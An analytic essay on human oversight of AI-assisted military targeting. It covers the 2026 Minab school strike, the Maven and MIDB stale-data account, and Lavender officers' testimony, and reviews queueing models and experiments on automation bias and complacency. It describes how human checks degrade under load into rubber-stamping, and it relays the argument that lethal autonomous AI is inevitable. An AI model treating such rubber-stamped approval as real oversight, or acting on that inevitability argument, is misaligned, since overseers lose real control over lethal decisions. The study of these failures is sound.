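On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a stray missile aimed at the military compound next door.

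The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, according to a US official, the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site, but the administration had not directly accepted blame. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, usually anonymously. Their account is detailed and fairly consistent, but outsiders cannot check it against the documents.

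The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Human Rights Watch (2026) uses satellite images to date the wall separating it from the base to between February and September 2016, and the school gained its own entrance without a security post. Images from 2018 showed painted structures, a football field and other signs of children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's website and years of online activity, so anybody searching for the school by name could have found it.

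In 2019, at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and remarked on them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. The remark never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials were working from imagery seven years out of date.

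That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Current US targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. So the fixed rule that should protect a school drew on the same records that listed this one as a military site, and one wrong entry would have defeated two seemingly separate safeguards.

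The campaign's pace left people little time to find the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising the target list, Hindustan Times reports. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, but the Maven Smart System cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon also has specialists who map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to strike, but it had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian report on Bloomberg's findings. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site.

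In the terms of Chow's rule, the schedule had raised the cost of referring any single target. But if the stale-record account is correct, the school, unlike an incoming missile, did not require a decision that morning. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, however, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. Such intelligence would explain some urgency. The leaks from the Pentagon inquiry do not mention it, and the two accounts will remain hard to reconcile until one side publishes its evidence.

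The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. According to The Free Press Journal, people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for data quality.

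Both accounts can be true, in which case everybody could assume that records were being checked for staleness when nobody was checking them. If staff believed that Maven would mark stale records, an unmarked target would have looked as if it had passed a check. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, which probably strengthened that impression. This goes beyond ordinary automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without enough checking, because staff were also relying on warnings that, by Palantir's account, Maven was never meant to give.

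It is still uncertain how far software shaped the choice of this target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no published account shows software choosing the school on its own. A planner with a paper list and the same database could have made the same mistake. More likely, the software sped up work on the list until fewer people had time to question an entry.

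Some later claims fit the picture of a missed exception less well. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter from late November, relays a legal analysis that draws on Bloomberg. According to the analysis, roughly three dozen people worked in the chain that led to the strike, and investigators found "high confidence throughout" it that the building was a military objective. The analysis also cites indications that commanders approved the strike despite critical warnings in the targeting database. This claim is third-hand and hard to reconcile with the unconnected note of 2019. If it is right, the system did contain an exception, and people passed over it. Better referral software would then have helped only if somebody had the time and the duty to act on the referral.

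### The checks added since

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already identified some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many flags the tools raise or how many prove correct. Both numbers matter, as the example of 10,000 recommendations shows.

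A check's value depends on which sources it consults. A second look at MIDB and the same old photographs would probably have cleared the school as a target again. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps. At Minab, this would have compared public evidence of the school with the military record. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy can label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch justifies referring the case to a person but can't settle it.

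A cruder fixed rule, with no AI, might have caught the error by referring to a person every target whose newest image is more than, say, two years old. The rule would create the most review work for countries that analysts have neglected. In the mid-2010s some US targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so the rule would have referred much of the list. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical information among several thousand outdated targets took more than a year.

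At the scale of the first day in Iran, a flag with the invented 5% false-alarm rate would refer about 50 of 1,000 targets to a person. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 25 hours. A team of ten could finish that in a morning, but Central Command reportedly had one person left in the job.

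## How many cases can one person handle, and how fast?

Those 25 hours are the minimum one reviewer would need for 50 targets. The calculation assumes that the next case is always ready when the last one ends and that no case is urgent. When cases arrive unpredictably and each has a deadline, one person can handle far fewer.

### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can treat an exception handler like a clerk at a single counter, where cases arrive, wait, get a decision and leave. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies this to a simulation in which one operator directs unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines.

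The simplest version is the M/M/1 queue. It has one server, cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and the time each case takes also varies at random. Suppose an operator needs two minutes per case on average and so can finish 30 an hour. The average wait before the operator looks at a case, in hours, is then

(share of the hour spent busy) ÷ (30 − cases arriving per hour).

At 20 cases an hour, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time and the wait is 4 minutes (0.667 ÷ 10 of an hour). At 27 cases an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the wait is 18 minutes (0.9 ÷ 3 of an hour). About a third more cases makes the wait more than four times as long.

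Now give each case an intervention window of three minutes. The share of cases that are still waiting after t hours is the busy share × e^(−(30 − arrivals per hour) × t), which gives these results:

| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Nobody has looked after 3 minutes | No decision after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 12% | 37% |
| 16 | 53% | 2.3 minutes | 26% | 50% |
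| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 40% | 61% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 59% | 74% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 77% | 86% |

In the busy hour of the invented air defence watch, the software would refer sixteen cases to the operator. The operator would have nothing to do for almost half of that hour, yet half the cases would still be undecided when the window closed, because random arrivals bunch together and some cases take longer than three minutes.

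The rule for referrals also needs the chance that an answer comes too late, which the last column gives as 61% at 20 cases an hour. With the same penalties as before (100 for an error and 5 for a referral), the software should ask for consent only on tracks that it scores below 59%, and offer a veto only on those below 87%. With no risk of a late answer, both limits were 95%. Lower limits mean fewer referrals and a shorter queue, so a crew can't sensibly set the limits without also deciding how many people will answer.

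### Where military work breaks the model

Some of the model's assumptions are pessimistic. If every case took exactly two minutes, the average waits would halve, to 2 minutes at 20 cases an hour and 9 minutes at 27. Operators can also take the most urgent cases first instead of in order of arrival, which shortens the wait for those cases and lengthens it for the rest. But the software usually has to judge which cases are urgent before a person has looked at them.

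In the model, cases wait until an operator handles them, but in air defence a case ends when the missile hits or the countdown runs out, even if no one has looked at it. The queue stays short because cases leave it unhandled, so a log that recorded waiting times only for the cases an operator reached could make an overloaded watch appear to be keeping up.

The steady arrival rate is the assumption that matters most, because attackers try to arrive together. Suppose 10 cases come in at the same moment and nothing else happens for an hour. The average rate is 10 an hour, for which the table gives a wait of one minute, but the operator starts the second case after two minutes, the third after four and the last after 18. The average wait is 9 minutes, and 8 of the 10 cases wait past a three-minute window.

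In an example from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC, 2024), a salvo of missiles flying at 600 miles an hour takes 30 minutes to cover its 300-mile range. A crew warned at launch could work through several cases in that time. If the ship's radar first detected the missiles 20 miles away, the crew would have two minutes for all of them.

Adding operators helps more than in proportion to their number, provided they share one queue. If two operators each receive 20 cases an hour separately, 40% of the cases wait more than three minutes. If they share a single queue of 40 cases an hour, about 20% do, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a backlog. Both then need the same training and the same information about events. If 10 cases arrived at once, six would still wait more than three minutes.

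### Fan-out

Robotics researchers came to the same problem by counting vehicles instead of cases. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, which they treat more broadly as "interaction effort", is what it takes to bring the robot back up. Then

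fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

A drone that flies well alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of 10.

Olsen and Goodrich point out several ways the formula can mislead. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting more work done. An operator who distrusts a robot will step in before it needs help. Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. And if all the robots crowd into the same space, adding another may achieve nothing even when the operator has attention to spare.

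The formula also depends on perfect timing. Ten drones keep the operator busy every minute only if each needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. If they need help at random times, the queueing formula for a fixed group of machines gives an average wait of two minutes for one minute of attention. On average, between one and two of the 10 drones are waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting to the formula:

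fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With two minutes of waiting, the number of drones one operator can handle falls from 10 to four. Cummings and Mitchell count both the time a drone waits in a queue while the operator deals with another and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

To measure both, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The participants were mostly officers, officer cadets and students, and none had operated drones in service. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events that required new plans and one with 13. Three people used a text table of the schedule, three used a graphical timeline, and three used a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes. The last three used software that armed and fired the weapons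 itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

On average, a drone spent 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 264 seconds waiting for the operator to notice a problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the veto arrangement, which had removed most of the routine work.

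The group that received recommendations did worst under the heavier load. Its members spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Several hard replanning problems then arrived together late in the session, and long queues formed. Three people per display is too few to show much about which display is best. Under both workloads, though, the largest source of waiting time was operators not noticing problems.

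### How wide a span?

The span of supervision is the number of systems or cases one person can oversee effectively. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the largest spans that earlier studies had reported. One person could manage one or two drones that needed help with both navigation and sensors. With automated navigation and software that proposed actions for approval, one person could manage four or five. One person could manage 8 to 12 only when the software acted without waiting for approval in at least part of the job.

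In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. They did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 12.

These maximums are probably too high for real operators. All the studies used simulators, nearly all used identical vehicles, and the usual standard was whether an expert observer found the performance acceptable. When researchers instead accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delay, the best number of combat drones was between two and four, and performance fell markedly beyond about five. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. In the queue example, an operator reaches 70% at 21 cases an hour, when the average wait is already close to five minutes.

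Better software has since lengthened neglect time, so these counts may be out of date. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the formula still overestimates how many robots one person can control. They separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the number a person controls falls further below it as the gap between the two times grows. In the earlier example, an operator who checks each drone after four minutes, when it could safely fly alone for nine, can handle five drones instead of 10. Better autonomy would not raise that number until the operator trusted it.

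There is no settled number of AI agents that one person can supervise, partly because nobody has agreed what counts as one agent when an agent may start several others. Richard and colleagues report that, in studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene consistently ranks among the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often ahead of experience. They sketch a command system that reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes. The number of items each officer faces then depends on how fast the system produces them, and the officer has least time for each when the fighting is heaviest. They recommend recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and why, because an approval rate near 100% may mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking.

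### When the machine produces the cases

A fan-out of 10 applies to vehicles that occasionally need help. Planning software, by contrast, creates work with every option it produces, because each one needs review. In the second DASH experiment, two vendors' tools produced about 300 options per problem. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human operators needed to do the job without the software.

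Nobody would review all 300 cases. An operator who reads only the top 10 needs less than two minutes and can spend more than ten seconds on each, but the ranking then determines which 290 the operator never sees.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole headquarters. At 1,000 targets a day, the rate General Kurilla described, half an hour of review per target comes to 500 hours of work a day. That would take 21 reviewers on duty at all times if they worked without pauses, or about 30 if they were busy no more than 70% of the time. With three shifts a day, the headquarters would need about 90 reviewers. An army can find that many people, but it has to decide to do so before the backlog starts to grow.

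### What overloaded people do

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people in this position will stop making decisions in any real sense. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, which appears to date from late 2024, takes its title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They hide the ones they can't wrap in their clothes and mouths, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates, orders the belt to run faster.

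The argument starts from sensors, autonomous weapons and networks that generate more decisions, each more complex, while people lose control of the clock. A bottleneck forms at the human step. People under that strain can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect them to improvise in one of these ways:

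- They bundle decisions, approving a whole package of recommendations at once.
- They defer to the machine and skip the checks that the procedure requires.
- They change the settings without permission, for example by lowering a case's priority, allowing themselves longer to respond, hiding detail, or letting the software settle more cases alone.

The queue shows how tempting this would be. At 27 cases an hour, an operator who spends 90 seconds on each case instead of two minutes cuts the average wait from 18 minutes to about three. Raising the threshold for referral so that 20 cases arrive each hour instead of 27 cuts it to four. The shorter wait is visible on the screen, but any errors the operator would have caught in the other 30 seconds are not.

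Bundling several cases into one approval is sometimes reasonable. Ten identical drones flying in formation, for example, may need only one decision. Bundling is riskier when the cases have little in common. If 20 unrelated recommendations are each 97% likely to be right, approving them together carries a 46% chance of at least one mistake.

Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people in charge of key decisions will "almost certainly not work" in high-intensity war, though it may in other settings, and that AI systems with authority to kill are probably inevitable. Their first conclusion is stronger than their second. Bottlenecks form when cases arrive faster than people can review them, but the essay offers no experiment on how soldiers respond to them. Even if human approval fails, that doesn't show the software would decide well without it. Commanders could also add reviewers or accept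 fewer strikes, at least where the enemy doesn't set the schedule.

### Twenty seconds per target

Some evidence from a real war comes from intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select people as bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said that the targets "never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. Another described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

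The Israeli military disputed this account in April 2024. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check either version against the military's records.

If the officers' account is right, it supports the argument about overload less than it seems to. Checking 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. The officer may have had many other duties, but a normal shift would have allowed several minutes per target if this were the only task. The backlog is a better reason to hurry, since 36,000 targets take 200 hours to check at 20 seconds each and 18,000 hours at half an hour each. Even so, a commander could have let a list of people wait, unlike a raid of incoming missiles. The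 20 seconds probably reflect what superiors expected of the check more than the limits of human speed.

### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

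Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives examples of exempt systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. These include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, and guns that intercept artillery shells and mortar rounds. The minimum time would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles, and the services could require longer.

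The number comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal understanding of the road, and extra time helps little after about seven. Targeting officers have a harder task, because a driver who looks up sees the road itself, while an officer may see only a label and a score. In Viteznik's own opening scene, a naval officer has a 94% confidence score and no time to ask whether the intercepted signal came from the vessel in the picture, and five seconds wouldn't be enough for her to find out.

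For an upper limit on decision time, Viteznik cites research in which position reports that were ten seconds old made it harder to identify friendly forces. But that shows the effect of stale data, which differs from the effect of giving someone ten seconds to think. The group accepts that time is "necessary but insufficient" and that operators also need training and displays that show the basis of a recommendation.

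If China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, a mandatory pause could let them fire first. Viteznik replies that US forces already live with delays in their networks, that Aegis and Patriot crews already have a few seconds to intervene, and that the waiver covers urgent cases. The point about networks is weak, since the pause would add to those delays. The waiver is a better answer, but if commanders used it routinely in a major war, the minimum pause would apply mostly to decisions where speed mattered least. It might still be worth having, because those decisions include planned attacks on buildings and people, where waiting five seconds does almost no harm.

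The larger gap is that the proposal sets a minimum time per engagement but doesn't limit how many engagements can run at once. If ten recommendations arrived together, each could wait the required five seconds while the operator had an average of half a second to review each one. Limiting how many engagements one person may supervise at once would address this directly, but the number of trained people on watch would then limit the rate of fire.

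## What does supervising do to attention and judgement?

A limit on simultaneous engagements would give an operator more time for each one, but an operator with spare time can still miss a problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the simulated drones lost far more time to problems their operators had not noticed than to waiting in a queue.

In the invented air defence watch, software removes work by taking over data entry and settling the easy cases. But the operator still has to watch, and takes on new jobs, such as learning how the software treats different tracks and judging when to distrust it. If the software fails, the operator has seconds to work out what is in the sky. Someone who had labelled every track by hand at a manual console would already know, because the labelling would have kept their picture of the sky up to date.

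### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed contacts late in a patrol. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Young servicemen sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step each second. About 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the men pressed a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then got slightly worse for the rest of the session.

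Most of the decline therefore came within the first hour. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance, which supports short turns at a console. But short turns require more people, and some knowledge of the situation is lost at each handover. An operator who took over after the airfield called about the medical flight would know about it only if a colleague passed the message on.

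Rarity makes people miss more targets, even without a long watch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target tend to end each search sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

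The reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations faces similar odds, because under 2% of the flagged cases are real errors. The flag catches 9 of the 10 errors, but a reviewer who missed 30% of those 9 would catch about 6. The 30% is only a rough guide, because checking a target is a different task from spotting a spanner.

Cowen and Williams blame complacency partly on long stable periods with few critical decisions, and recommend simulated events to keep operators alert. Airport security systems already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays. An air defence crew could add simulated tracks to its display, but it would have to be certain that no interceptor could launch at one and that nobody would dismiss a real aircraft as a test.

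### Taking over when the software fails

People who only monitor a system notice its failures later and recover from them less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually attribute it to a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the explanation in 1995. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions, and had anywhere from full control to none. When the system failed and they had to decide for themselves, students who had relied on it took longer, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Both effects were weaker when students had kept more control.

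Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People generally remember what they worked out better than what they only read. In the invented watch, an operator who phoned the airfield and typed "civil" will probably remember that aircraft an hour later, but one who saw the software type it may not.

Operators may also be poor judges of their own readiness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports an Australian study in which drivers using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. If the same holds for operators at a console, asking them whether they are keeping up won't reveal much.

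Situation awareness doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

A simulated weapon-release task offers some support for keeping a person in the last step. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew the simulation manually, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots steered more accurately with either kind of automation than without it, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone justifies leaving release to the pilot. But a faster response doesn't show that the pilot would refuse to fire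 on a wrongly identified target, which is the protection people usually expect from human control of the trigger.

### Trusting software that is nearly always right

In this research, complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 24 volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, but missed some. Volunteers whose software had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose software alternated between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. In a follow-up, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught almost all the faults the software missed.

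The follow-up suggests that the volunteers could have seen the faults but were looking elsewhere. That is partly sensible, since an operator with two other jobs should look less often at a gauge that the software has handled correctly for an hour. But an hour of correct answers about airliners is weak evidence of how the software will handle an unfamiliar drone.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias have largely the same cause, the way people distribute their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Ordering operators to "stay vigilant" is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

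Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the software raised no alert. For example, the operator never looks at the light aircraft because it isn't on the list of doubtful tracks. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, the operator looks at the aircraft and remembers the airfield's call, but still lets the countdown run because the screen says "drone".

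### The trade-off across experiments

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the software did more within a stage of the task, or took over later stages such as choosing the action. They called the pattern they found the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

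The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by level of automation and by results, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means every increase went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
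| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better routine work and lower workload, but with poorer awareness and poorer recovery from failures. However, only five of the nine experiments on failure found that recovery got worse with more automation, and two of the 12 on workload found that workload rose. The method uses ranks, so it can't show how much worse recovery became.

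The trade-off was steepest where software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared conditions on both sides of that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. If the boundary is real, it matters for military systems because it separates software that labels a track "drone" from software that recommends an engagement or ranks the aircraft to send.

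### The challenge from the control room

Most of those 18 experiments used students in simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report a test in which crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator while software did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on how they handled failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so it is risky to predict from a laboratory task how a control room will behave.

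Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve that did not close, so the plant failed and the support software did not.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various readings were, when what matters in a failure is knowing their current values.
- The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
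- With only eight crews, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objections about the awareness test and the number of crews are the most damaging. The objection about the valve is weaker, because real accidents often start with a faulty part or sensor while the software runs as designed. The test may also have been too easy because every scenario included a stuck valve, so by the second or third the crews had reason to look for one.

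Finding no effect with eight crews doesn't rule one out, but it doesn't confirm the laboratory pattern either. That pattern is fairly well established for students in simulated tasks, but Wickens and colleagues call the question open for experienced crews in complex settings. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, too few to show whether expertise protects people. Aviation accident reports often mention lost awareness, but they can't settle the question because they leave out flights where the crew recovered.

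### Advice from an algorithm in nine countries

Background knowledge might change how much people trust a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten pictures, each for 7 or 10 seconds, with some features hidden.

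Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation they could accept or ignore. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

The chance that someone changed their answer after advice from the algorithm was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People also switched more often when the pictures were harder and less often if they had done well in practice.

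The differences are small, and switching wasn't always an error, because half of the advice was correct on average. The participants also barely beat chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of how willing people are to rely on an algorithm than of how often that reliance leads to mistakes.

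### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets adopted it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for background, trust in AI and practice scores.

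The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 44% and 45% of the rounds, and concludes that people ignore good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

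The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77% right against 52% for the civilians, and people can reject wrong advice more easily when they can see the answer themselves. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of that advantage, but other differences remain. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the civilians. The researchers suspect that training explains the result but acknowledge they can't prove it.

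The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets seem to have taken the test record into account, so trainers might help crews decide when to rely on their software by telling them where it has and hasn't been tested.

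### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Designers often respond to misplaced trust by having the software show its reasoning. In the evidence Richard and colleagues collected, this tends to improve situation awareness and people's use of automation, though some designs add mental work and results vary between tasks. Displaying uncertainty improves reliance in some tasks. Explanations alone are often not enough, and can increase over-reliance when they are hard to follow or only make an answer sound more plausible.

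An explanation drawn from the same outdated records as the recommendation, as could have happened at Minab, would only make the mistake more convincing. An explanation helps more when it includes a detail, such as the date of a photograph, that the reviewer can check against a separate source.

Confidence scores have a similar limit. In the invented watch, displaying them would have made the wrong label on the light aircraft look more reliable, because its score was high.

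Designs that make people do some of the thinking seem to work better. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective measures against automation bias encouraged users to question the software's output and verify it independently. Cowen and Williams want displays that set out each step of a decision and require the operator to criticise it or explore alternatives. Both approaches take time. A planner with half an hour to assess a building can look for the strongest evidence against striking it, but an operator with a 15-second countdown can do little more than read the label.

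### When a better aid makes a worse team

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and synergy, where person and software together do better than either alone. Synergy is the hardest to achieve. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where the AI alone outperformed the person alone.

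A human reviewer can make a system less accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose software is right 95 times in 100, and a reviewer catches half of its five errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its 95 correct answers. The reviewer fixes 2.5 answers and spoils 3.8, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%. To break even, the reviewer could overrule at most about one correct answer in 38. If the software were right 99% of the time and the reviewer still caught half its errors, the limit would be about one in 200, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

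A drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a reason to remove the reviewer. Under the penalties used earlier, an error by the software carries a penalty of 100. If wrongly overruling the software carries a penalty of 5, because a strike waits for a second look, then for every 100 cases the reviewer prevents 250 points of penalties and adds 19. When the target is an incoming missile, though, wrongly overruling the software may deserve as large a penalty as any other error, in which case the reviewer does more harm than good.

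Complacency adds to the problem, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose one aid is wrong 10 times in 100 and its wary reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so three get through. A better aid is wrong five times in 100, but its reviewer has stopped looking closely and catches 30%, so 3.5 get through. Kahn and colleagues cite a review with a related finding, that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

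A commander could measure what the reviewer catches, for example by planting known errors among the recommendations, and then compare the software with and without a reviewer. Judged by the software's accuracy alone, a better aid would look like an improvement even as more errors reached the weapon. Making the software worse on purpose would be a poor remedy, since its errors also harm people.

### How little comes from crews in combat

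Most participants in these experiments were students, volunteers and civilians answering surveys. The servicemen watched a clock, and the cadets took a survey that lasted a median of 12 minutes and could earn them bonus points in a course. Nobody in any of these studies was under attack. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries use AI as limited, and their experiment could not test errors of omission.

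Laboratory results could underestimate or overestimate how well operators perform in combat. Crews in danger have more reason to pay attention than students in an experiment, and Mackworth found that a telephone message urging his watchkeepers to try harder improved their performance for a while. But experiments usually include several failures in one session, and people tend to be worst at detecting the first. An operator whose software fails once in a year of watches is in effect always dealing with a first failure.

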